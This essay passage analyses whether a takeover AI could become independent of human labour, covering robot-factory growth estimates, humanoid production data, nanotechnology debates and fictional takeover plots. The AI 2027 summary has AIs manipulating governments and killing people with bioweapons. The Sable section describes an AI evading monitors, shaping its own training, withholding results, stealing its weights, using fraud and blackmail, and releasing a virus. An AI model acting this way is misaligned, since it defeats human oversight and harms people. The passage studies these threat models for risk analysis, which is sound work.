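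In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises weapons to counter them. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive bureaucratic requirements. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build the factories.

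The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of their capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, they produce a million robots a month. On their own, the zones would double in size about once a year, but they grow faster because they can buy materials and equipment from the rest of the economy.

In 2029, the two countries end their arms race with a treaty and replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish but serves the misaligned AIs that designed it. The plot needs the treaty because, before it, the two countries' robots work for rival AIs that might fight each other. By the end of the year, people are dispensable. A few niche businesses still sell things to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap. Everyone else pretends to work or lives on a generous basic income.

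By early 2030, the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas people had kept for themselves, and for about three months it covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. The landscape looks much like the one in the composite story, but in this story people know who approved the buildings, and some have become trillionaires by investing in them.

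This plot deals with step 4 better than Bostrom's does. People do the physical work until robots can take it over, so the AI never has to rely on machines that nobody maintains. The plot's assumed speed needs more support.

The notes to *AI 2027* give a rough estimate of how long Tesla's Shanghai factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. The factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. Judging by the weight and floor area of the Empire State Building, the factory itself probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But most of the cars' weight arrives as steel and finished parts from other companies, and a car factory can't make another car factory. A better estimate would have to cover the whole production chain, from the mines to the machine tools.

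### Ten times the output from human workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar split the growth into stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. The first stage doesn't require good robots, because people still do the physical work. AI directs them, as it does the workers with earpieces that Cotra imagined, and coordinates whole factories.

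They multiply three gains to estimate how much this would increase physical output.

| Gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker produces more | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Firms are better organized | About 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More people do manual work | About 2 times | AI takes over office jobs, and the office workers switch |

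The product is twelve, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about ten. Its summary says this could happen within a few years.

Some of these gains probably overlap. Top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and buy good machines, so an AI that made everyone a good worker would already have captured some of the threefold gain. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials before they could produce twice as much. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that AI might make workers better than today's best. Even a threefold increase would greatly help in building the first robot factories.

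### How robots could double every year

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's hardware and plenty of cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare what they produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about 48% of the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that had been new buildings and equipment, manufacturing could have reproduced itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could get two to four times as much out of the same machines, so they estimate it would take a year or less.

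The other way is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot with human abilities could work three times as many hours and might do twice as much per hour if a skilled AI controlled it. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

But robots that doubled that quickly would need new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Accounting for this raises the estimate to one or two years. Removing human engineers and managers would cut costs and lower it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less. It also assumes a robot that can do every physical task as well as a person, which the critics dispute.

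The note also gives a looser estimate of a few years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, with people building them.

Even yearly doubling takes a while to matter if it begins with few robots. If 20,000 robots doubled every year, there would be 640,000 after five years, and they would pass 10 million after nine:

20,000 × 2⁹ = 10,240,000.

If the robot population doubled every two years, nine doublings would take eighteen years. But Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories gain experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the population. If the doubling time started at one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the nine doublings would take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years.

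### An economy that makes only machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. He published the analysis on LessWrong in 2026 as a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and summarized it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's buildings and equipment. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then works out which mix of industries would grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made. That economy has a great deal of machinery, metal and construction and almost no consumer goods. With the production methods of 2017, it would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction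 time.

Using the tables avoids the weakness in the Tesla calculation, because they include the mines, steelworks and power plants. They also help to explain why today's economy grows much more slowly. People consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and building many more factories would achieve little without workers to run them.

The existing economy would first have to change what it makes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would double about four years after full automation, then double again in about half that time. The number of robots would reach tens of millions within the first few years.

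Outside investment would affect the timing surprisingly little. Suppose the automated sector starts with nothing, receives investment *I* every year, and reinvests its own output so that it grows at a rate *g*. After *t* years, its stock of machines is

*K* = (*I*/*g*)(*e*ᵍᵗ − 1).

Cutting the investment to a tenth delays the sector only by the time it needs to grow tenfold by itself, a little over three years if it doubles yearly. Binder calculates that the economy's total output would double in about five years with an investment of 13% of GDP, and in about twelve years with 0.1%. So a single willing country might be enough to start the process. Binder thinks there would always be one, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than its neighbors.

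All of this depends on AI that can do any remote job a person can do. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### The jobs that would need a body

Binder also breaks down the work in this machine-making economy by task to see how much of it would require a robot. The shares of manual work in the table are calculated from his figures.

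| Kind of work | Share of all work | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are unnecessary or that someone could do remotely | Just over half | AI alone |
| Driving vehicles and operating machines such as cranes | 6% | Sensors and remote control |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% | Sensors and cameras |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% | Robot arms and simple grippers |
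| Manual work outdoors | About 11% | Rugged mobile machines |
| Manual work in maintenance and repair occupations | About 6% | General-purpose robots, with difficulty |

A third of the work therefore needs movement and dexterity, and maintenance and repair occupations account for 18% of that third. Factory work is the easiest part to automate because engineers can design the building around the machines. Construction tasks mostly involve heavy loads and need little precision. Repairs are harder because breakdowns differ, and technicians often have to find a connector by feel in a cramped space.

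Binder guesses that if people tried to automate everything now, they would fail at a few percent of the work. The hardest parts would be working by feel and handling floppy things such as cables. He expects engineers to avoid much of this work by designing equipment that robots can service, with modules that plug in and can be removed whole. That would help in new factories, but an AI that took over today's power plants would have to repair equipment designed for human hands.

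Binder doesn't think the tasks left to people would slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from all the other jobs could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. But at that point, the economy would employ as many people as it did at the start, and it would stop if they died. A robot economy could therefore become enormous while the AI still depended on people. Binder thinks someone would probably have automated the last tasks by then, and a takeover story of this kind works only if he is right.

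### Hands without a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that robots will soon have the dexterity needed to build other robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he responds to companies that plan to replace workers with humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots. He considers it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect these robots to do manual work as well as people and at a lower price within decades.

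Brooks accepts that AI has learned to handle speech, images and text from huge amounts of data. He argues that people had already found ways to record and transmit this data while keeping what a listener or viewer needs, but nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. When Brooks was writing, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids on videos of people at work, which leave out what the hands feel. He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away from their first profitable use.

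He illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

But she does light the match. A robot that took 28 seconds to do a seven-second job might still be worth buying if it was cheap and could work all night. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

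Robots have also improved quickly at some tasks that Brooks considered difficult. He cited a list of fifteen challenges from his colleague Benjie Holson, which included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Within months of Holson posting the list, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of the challenges using cameras and simple grippers. Holson then wrote a harder list, which robots have not completed. These demonstrations weaken the claim that robots need humanlike touch for everyday handling, but they are less relevant to a repair inside a cabinet, where a camera can't see the part.

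Brooks also warns that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near. A robot twice as tall as another needs about eight times as much energy to keep its balance, and some of that energy goes into its flailing legs if it falls. That danger would slow their arrival in homes and shared workplaces, though not in a factory without people. Brooks expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but he doesn't think they will look like people. His objections apply mainly to replacing workers one for one, and less to an economy that redesigns the work for machines.

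### Repairs and the last 1%

Timothy B. Lee's doubts are more about how widely robots will be deployed once they work. In his conversation with Ajeya Cotra, he describes visiting a university campus where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company was much larger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but suspects that maintenance took too much human work and that profits were too small.

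Lee expects humanoids to face the same problem on a larger scale. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years after a prototype has all the relevant human abilities to produce the 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots that could replace people.

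Reliability also affects how many people an AI would still need. Suppose a technician can repair one robot each working day. A million robots that each broke down once a week would need 200,000 technicians. If each broke down once a year, about 4,000 would be enough. Robots could do some of the repairs, but repair is among the jobs they are likely to learn last.

The last 1% of a job may also be the part that companies have the least reason to automate. Lee expects most companies to buy specialized machines that are cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and to pay a person to load the parts and deal with breakdowns. They could then grow by adding both machines and people. This is a serious problem for a story in which the pursuit of profit leads people to make the AI independent, because companies might stop automating at 99%.

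Cotra answers that nobody would have to automate each leftover task separately. She compares robots to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because companies trained them on a very wide range of text. She expects robots with similarly broad training to learn the remaining physical tasks, including ones that would never have justified building a specialized machine.

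### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Their forecasts for self-sufficient AI, which could carry on without any people, are decades apart.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI becomes self-sufficient | More likely than not within 10 years, possibly sooner | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; median of 50 years; a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens |
| What limits today's robots | More likely the AI that controls them than their bodies | Their hands, reliability, energy use and repair costs |
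| What would count against the forecast | General-purpose robotics stagnates, or machines take over few additional tasks in chip and power production | Humanoids quickly become more numerous, more capable, cheaper and easier to repair |

Cotra and Lee agree on most of what to watch. Cotra would like to see graphs of how robot hands improve and how many humanoids factories make. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra puts less weight on the human shape and would also count specialized machines.

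Slow progress in robotics would only partly count against Cotra's forecast. She also thinks a superintelligence might invent a smaller, partly biological replacement for robots, and doesn't think anyone can be sure the probability of that is very low.

### Humanoid production in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the number of humanoids was rising about as quickly as Lee's test requires. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the total for the year above 38,000.

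The exact numbers are uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that another firm counted only 19,100 shipments in the first half of the year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. But growth has been faster than some professional forecasters expected. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

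Adding Counterpoint's 38,000 to the 16,000 from 2025 gives about 54,000 robots, well above the 20,000 in the earlier example. The total would pass 10 million after eight doublings, which would take eight years at one doubling a year or four years at the recent pace.

That pace might not last. Denain and Rivière call it anomalous because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 suggests that this is still largely true. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that more than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Another 19% went to guiding visitors and serving shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000 of the 22,000. In the third quarter, most of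 the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

Some of the factory robots do real work. The largest manufacturer, Agibot, has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTech raised its planned 2026 shipments of Walker S humanoids to 5,000, from an earlier plan of between 2,000 and 3,000. The data collection could also matter more than its present output, since it may help produce the better control software that Cotra thinks robots lack.

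Shipment counts don't measure how long the robots run between repairs. A humanoid that dances in a park can spend a day in the workshop without stopping a production line, so strong sales for entertainment are weak evidence of reliability. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that manufacturers have shown they can build the robots at scale, and that the next test is whether the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to make production at that scale profitable.

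Making enough robots would be difficult but not obviously impossible. Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck.

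*AI 2027* has robot production reaching a million a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier, by the end of 2028. If all of these were humanoids, output would have to double about every four months from the third quarter of 2026 onward. The scenario doesn't specify the robots' shape. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most of those are vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière also assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that help to build robots, so a superintelligence might do better than their estimates, though it would still have to wait for the first factories.

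So far, the evidence on robot numbers favors Cotra, but the evidence on repairs is too thin to favor either Cotra or Lee. Factories that already use humanoids could provide more evidence. If they need fewer technicians per robot as they expand, the AI's dependence on people is shrinking. But if they hire technicians as fast as they buy robots, Lee's objection would still hold even if production kept doubling for years.

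## Microscopic machines and engineered organisms

In some takeover stories, the AI builds microscopic factories instead of robots. The factories run on sunlight, take materials from their surroundings and copy themselves. With them, the AI would need no power grid, chip plant or human workers. If one factory broke, the others would soon replace it.

Small size also allows fast growth. Halving a cube's width doubles its surface area per gram, so it can take in materials faster relative to what it needs. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion therefore puts nanotechnology last, as a stage that follows robot factories and grows faster than they do. Some bacteria double in number within hours, fruit flies within days, and rats in about six weeks.

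If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, could copy itself, its population would have to double 70 times to reach a thousand tonnes. That would take ten weeks at one doubling a day, or 70 years at one doubling a year, the rate estimated for robot factories. Both figures assume that the machines never run short of light or materials.

The argument that an AI could get such machines has three premises:

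1. They are physically possible.
2. A superintelligence could design them with few experiments.
3. A small order to a commercial laboratory would be enough to start the process.

### From Drexler to Yudkowsky

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In the most notorious scenario, as University of Toronto Magazine describes it, replicators powered by the sun and carried by the wind consume every living thing and leave behind a "grey goo". Drexler later called such scenarios popular fantasies that grew out of a few statements in the book, and wrote that the ideas behind those statements were obsolete within a few years. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* is about tiny factories with molecular gears, belts and arms.

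GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that someone would have to design self-replicating machines deliberately, and calls it highly uncertain whether anyone could. The need for deliberate design makes accidental grey goo less likely, but in a takeover story the AI designs the machines on purpose.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay turned the idea into a route for an AI that has only an internet connection. Each stage is supposed to free it from something:

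1. The AI designs molecules that will assemble themselves into a simple machine, so it does not need a research program.
2. A company makes the molecules and an unsuspecting person combines them, so the AI does not need hands.
3. The crude machine follows the AI's instructions and builds better machines, so the AI no longer needs the company.
4. Those machines build still better ones, ending in molecular nanotechnology, so the AI no longer needs human industry.

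*AGI Ruin* repeats this route and describes the final machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls the route a "lower bound" because he expects a superintelligence to find a better method than one he can think of. It is a lower bound only if it would work, and his critics dispute that it would.

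In a later online discussion, he described a version that needs less new engineering. He pointed out that algae are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and said a superintelligence could take them over and use them to build enough computing hardware to keep itself running after people were gone.

### What algae prove

Algae show that a factory a few thousandths of a millimeter wide can run on sunlight and reproduce without workers. Their ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, follow genetic instructions that people can already edit. A ribosome can only link amino acids into proteins, but some of those proteins make the cell's other materials.

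Algae don't show that such a factory could build a computer. The human brain is better evidence for that, because cells grow it and it runs on about 20 watts. But a brain takes years to grow and learn, and nobody knows how to load an existing AI onto living tissue. The AI would have to either grow hardware that could run its software or redesign itself for very different hardware. Yudkowsky's short description doesn't explain how it would do either.

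Energy would be less of a problem. If algae stored 2% of the sunlight that reached them, they would collect about 4 watts per square meter, a tenth of what solar panels average. Supplying 10 megawatts would take 2.5 square kilometers of algae, a tiny fraction of the ocean's surface.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's machines was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, describes two objections Smalley raised in 2001. A machine that placed atoms one at a time would need many fingers to control all the atoms nearby, but fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom might not come off in the right place.

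Drexler answered in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization he had cofounded. He wrote that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need fingers. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley then accepted that tools resembling enzymes or ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but argued that they would need water, which would limit what they could make. Drexler replied in a letter reprinted in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but that none had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water.

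Drexler was right that precise chemistry doesn't require fingers, since every living cell does it without them. Smalley's claim that it requires water was too broad, because chemists control many reactions without it. But refuting these objections didn't produce a working machine, and stickiness turned out to be a real problem when people tried to design one.

### Ten months with a diamond

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined those attempts in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The title mocks a phrase from *AGI Ruin*. Diamondoid materials are built from stiff cages of carbon atoms, like those in diamond.

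In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build Drexler's machines and hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. One of its first tasks was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, a tool can hold atoms only by bonding to them. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools failed to deposit the atoms four times out of five, and the other failed every time. A later paper reported that the better tool would work reliably, but titotal was skeptical because pulling the atoms off again takes less energy than leaving them there.

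Only one team in the collaboration, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, did experiments. The group worked with diamond for ten months and got a few blurry images of its surface. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The group switched to silicon and had much more success, but the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

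titotal guesses that at the current rate of research, nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Moriarty also considers Yudkowsky's scenario very distant. Researchers first arranged single atoms on a surface around 1990, and 33 years later nobody had used the same kind of tool to build even a simple three-dimensional structure. Enthusiasts have often been too optimistic. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

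This history shows how hard the work has been for people, but ten months by one team is a very small test of what is possible. titotal's discussion of AI also covers only about the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion, so it leaves out the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's argument. When a commenter complained about this, titotal replied that the post investigated one proposed weapon and had never claimed to refute AI risk as a whole.

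### Whether a machine could improve on a cell

The pseudonymous blogger bhauth argues more broadly in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023) that no self-replicating microscopic machine could work on fundamentally different principles from life and be superior to it. The post covers more than a dozen proposed improvements, including metal parts, diamond shells and rigid arms, and gives chemical reasons why each would fail or why cells already do something similar.

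The central argument, made by bhauth, is that a machine would need enzymes to copy itself. It would have to control many chemical reactions, which takes flexible molecules that can grip their ingredients and change shape. At ordinary temperatures, such molecules shake violently, so a rigid arm could not use them to place anything exactly. The machine would also have to be full of water, because its parts would otherwise clump together, whereas building with diamond requires a vacuum because the ingredients are so reactive. A working machine would therefore need enzymes, water and ribosomes, which ordinary cells already have, and adding rigid arms would be useless.

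One reader replied that bhauth considers changes one at a time, while a designer could combine several that solve one another's problems. The reader also thought nanomachines could be useful without copying themselves faster than bacteria. Modified organisms could do the growing, and dry machines could make things that organisms can't, such as very fast computers. Newer chip factories already use more energy and material per transistor, but the chips are good enough to justify it.

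bhauth also argues that if someone slightly smarter than von Neumann could invent such machines, bhauth would at least be able to see how. This is much weaker than the chemistry, since experts often fail to see how to do something until someone does it.

Even if bhauth is right about the chemistry, an AI that modified algae would have to get them to make things no alga has ever made, rather than make them better replicators.

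### Static cling and spider silk

A few weeks after titotal's investigation, the argument turned to why flesh is weaker than diamond. To explain how engineered machines could be much tougher than living cells, Yudkowsky had often said that something like static cling holds proteins together, while diamond has covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons.

titotal objected that every protein is a chain of covalently bonded atoms. Yudkowsky answered that a material breaks at its weakest point, so a structure of steel beams joined with tape is only as strong as the tape. He added that evolution misses many good designs because it usually needs each small change to be useful by itself. A wheel is no use without a bearing, and a bearing is no use without a wheel.

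In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth replied that a large object's strength depends less on its chemical bonds than on its structure, including how easily cracks spread. Spider silk can be stronger than steel, and a hard blow can break a large diamond more easily than it can break some protein materials. Cells also contain many kinds of rotating molecular motors, so evolution has produced rotating parts more often than Yudkowsky thought. Bones contain calcium minerals because the ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them, whereas the ingredients for diamond would react with the enzymes that handled them. A reader asked why an enzyme couldn't build diamond, since cells often join carbon atoms. bhauth explained that it is much harder to attach a fourth neighbor to a carbon atom that already has three, and the reader agreed.

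bhauth's account of the materials is more convincing, but it makes little difference to whether an AI could become independent of people. As another commenter pointed out, a solar collector lying on the ground works as well as one on a tall diamond stalk. Tougher machines would make better weapons, but an AI that wanted to replace human industry would mainly need them to reproduce, follow instructions and build computers.

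### Designing without trial and error

The second premise is harder to test because no superintelligence exists. *AGI Ruin* points out that the program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence to learn far more from each observation than people do. In theory, each yes-or-no result can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 20 results could pick out one design from a million.

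Real experiments are usually much less informative. If only one design in a hundred works, a test that shows only success or failure provides, on average, about a twelfth as much information. The AI would learn more by finding out how each design had failed, but that takes instruments. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of Go, and each new game took little time or computation. As titotal notes, a laboratory has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed, for example because a colleague contaminated the samples.

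Simulation could replace some of these experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics describe chemistry very well, but solving them exactly is impractical for all but the smallest systems. With one common approximation, the computing required grows as the cube of the number of atoms, so a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle ten times as many atoms. With a more accurate method, the requirement grows as the seventh power, and the same computer can handle fewer than three times as many. In *For FAI*, a scientist who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living compares building a microscopic machine from a few bottles of chemicals to making Lego models by shaking the bin while blindfolded.

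Arguments like this have been wrong before. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. The general folding problem is still extremely hard, but AlphaFold didn't have to solve every possible case. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades. An AI could use that knowledge to redesign living things, but no similar data exists for diamond machines, because nobody has built any.

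Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology by failing a million times, because that would cost too much. He concludes that it would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere. But there is a wide range between one attempt and a million. If a design has 20 parts, each with a 90% chance of working the first time, the chance that they all work is only 12%. If the AI could test each part separately, it would need about 22 tests, which would take five months at one a week. If each part had only a 10% chance, it would need about 200 tests, or almost four years. Testing ten versions of a part at once would shorten that to about seven months.

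So a superintelligence could work far faster than human researchers and still need much longer than the week in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Extra experiments also weaken the third premise. A person with a beaker could tell the AI that nothing had happened, but not why. To find out why, the AI would need instruments and repeat orders, which would give more people a chance to ask what the work was for. The AI could avoid much of this if a company had already put it in charge of an automated laboratory.

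### What AI had designed by 2026

AI can already do part of the first stage of Yudkowsky's plan. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. Researchers now use AI to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, as well as some simple enzymes. In 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Most of the viruses did not work, and those that did could not reproduce without a living bacterium, so they were far from being independent factories.

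AI is also better at proposing materials than at making them. Researchers can know that a crystal would be stable without knowing how to produce it. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

A self-replicating factory would need hundreds of different parts that work together. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, and they didn't know what 149 of them did. They could build it without knowing because they had started from a natural bacterium and removed what it could live without. An AI that started from algae could likewise keep the parts it didn't understand. It would still have to add the ability to make computers, which is far harder than designing a protein or a small virus.

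### Why a plague could not replace the factory

Yudkowsky won't use an engineered pandemic as a plainer example, because it would kill people without giving the AI any infrastructure. He also worries that people would imagine a film in which the survivors hunt down the AI's hidden base.

In the online discussion where he explained this, one participant replied that an example based on a disputed technology loses more people than one that sounds like a film. The participant had tried a plainer story on fewer than ten people, who seemed to find it more convincing. Another suggested using a pandemic to explain how people could die and ordinary robots to explain how the AI could survive. Someone replied that a moderately intelligent AI could not rebuild the economy with today's robots, but a superintelligence probably could.

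If that is right, an AI could take over without nanotechnology. But a commenter on titotal's post pointed out that the story in which everyone dies without warning depends on it. An AI that relied on robots would first need factories and power plants that people could see. In a comment on bhauth's reply to Yudkowsky, the same person noted that measures against a sudden takeover have almost nothing in common with measures against a gradual loss of control, so it matters which one people expect.

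### Cotra's and Lee's estimates

Cotra and Lee also discussed this route to self-sufficient AI. Cotra finds it hard to give the route a very low probability. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce something small, self-replicating and partly biological. This version is more plausible than Yudkowsky's original route because it leaves time for experiments.

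Lee thinks enough smart AIs would probably work something out eventually, but it might take an entirely different kind of technology and decades of development. He points out that airplanes are in some ways much more sophisticated than birds, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. They also can't make a robot hand that heals after a cut. Birds, hands and algae show that such machines, including microscopic factories, are possible, but people have studied all three for a long time without learning how to build one from scratch.

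Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI systems far more intelligent than the best human scientists could discover radically new technology. titotal's guess of 60 years can't settle the disagreement, because it assumes research continues at its current rate.

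## Using people until they can be replaced

An AI without microscopic factories or enough robots could keep people running the power plants and chip factories, and turn on them only once machines could do all their jobs. Several takeover stories get past step 4 this way. They differ mainly in why people keep working. The AI might pay them, win them over or threaten them, or companies and governments might put it in charge because it does the job well.

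All of these happen in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable.

### Sable's three years among people

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes the book's plot. A company called Galvanic runs its AI, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable thinks better the more GPUs it has. After an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring programs can no longer detect when it is thinking about escape. Sable has no internet connection, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever thinking solves the problems, so it repeats certain thoughts while it works, and the training builds them into later versions. It holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof would attract too much attention. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to large companies.

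The copies at these companies start working together to steal the file that contains Sable. They obtain 2,000 GPUs by stealing them, committing fraud, blackmailing people or using spare capacity in other people's data centers. A copy that nobody monitors now coordinates the rest. Galvanic is about to release a smaller model, Sable-mini, to the public, and Sable secretly replaces it with a version of its own design. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini take remote freelance jobs, using fake video in the interviews. They also befriend lonely people and run scams. A human helper sets up robots for Sable in a remote barn.

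Three months later, Sable is mainly worried about rival AIs. It sabotages other companies but can't reach some military laboratories. It wants to weaken people's control without losing the industry it runs on, so it arranges the release of an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Sable-mini can propose a cure for an individual patient in about an hour, and people devote every GPU in the world to running it. This lets Sable choose whom to save. After six months, a tenth of humanity is dead, and so many jobs are vacant that nobody resists automation any more. A year later, the cancers return, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead workers.

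People and robots then run the infrastructure together, with fewer people over time. About three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself without changing its aims. It becomes superintelligent, develops microscopic factories in about a week, and no longer needs people. It may kill them directly, or they may die when its fusion reactors heat the Earth until the oceans boil.

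| Stage | Who does the physical work | Where the power and chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| Test at Galvanic | Galvanic's staff and suppliers | The company's GPUs and the ordinary grid |
| Escape and growth, about five months | The existing workforce, plus people Sable pays, befriends, deceives or blackmails | Customers' computers and 2,000 more GPUs; the ordinary grid |
| Plague | Surviving workers, who are trying to stop it | Every GPU in the world; power plants that people still run |
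| Replacement | Fewer people and more humanoid robots | Existing data centers and power plants |
| Superintelligence | Machines alone | New computers and fusion reactors that machines build |

The virus gives chip engineers and power plant crews a stronger reason than ever to go to work, because their families' lives depend on the computers. Sable can rely on their labor even though they aren't loyal to it, and hardly anyone knows that it has aims of its own.

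Choosing whom to save also protects the industry from losing people it depends on. Suppose 10,000 essential jobs each depended on a team of three specialists. If a tenth of all people died at random, about 10 teams would lose all their members, and if half died, about 1,250 would. Sable could prevent most of these losses, but it would first have to identify the specialists, including those at obscure suppliers.

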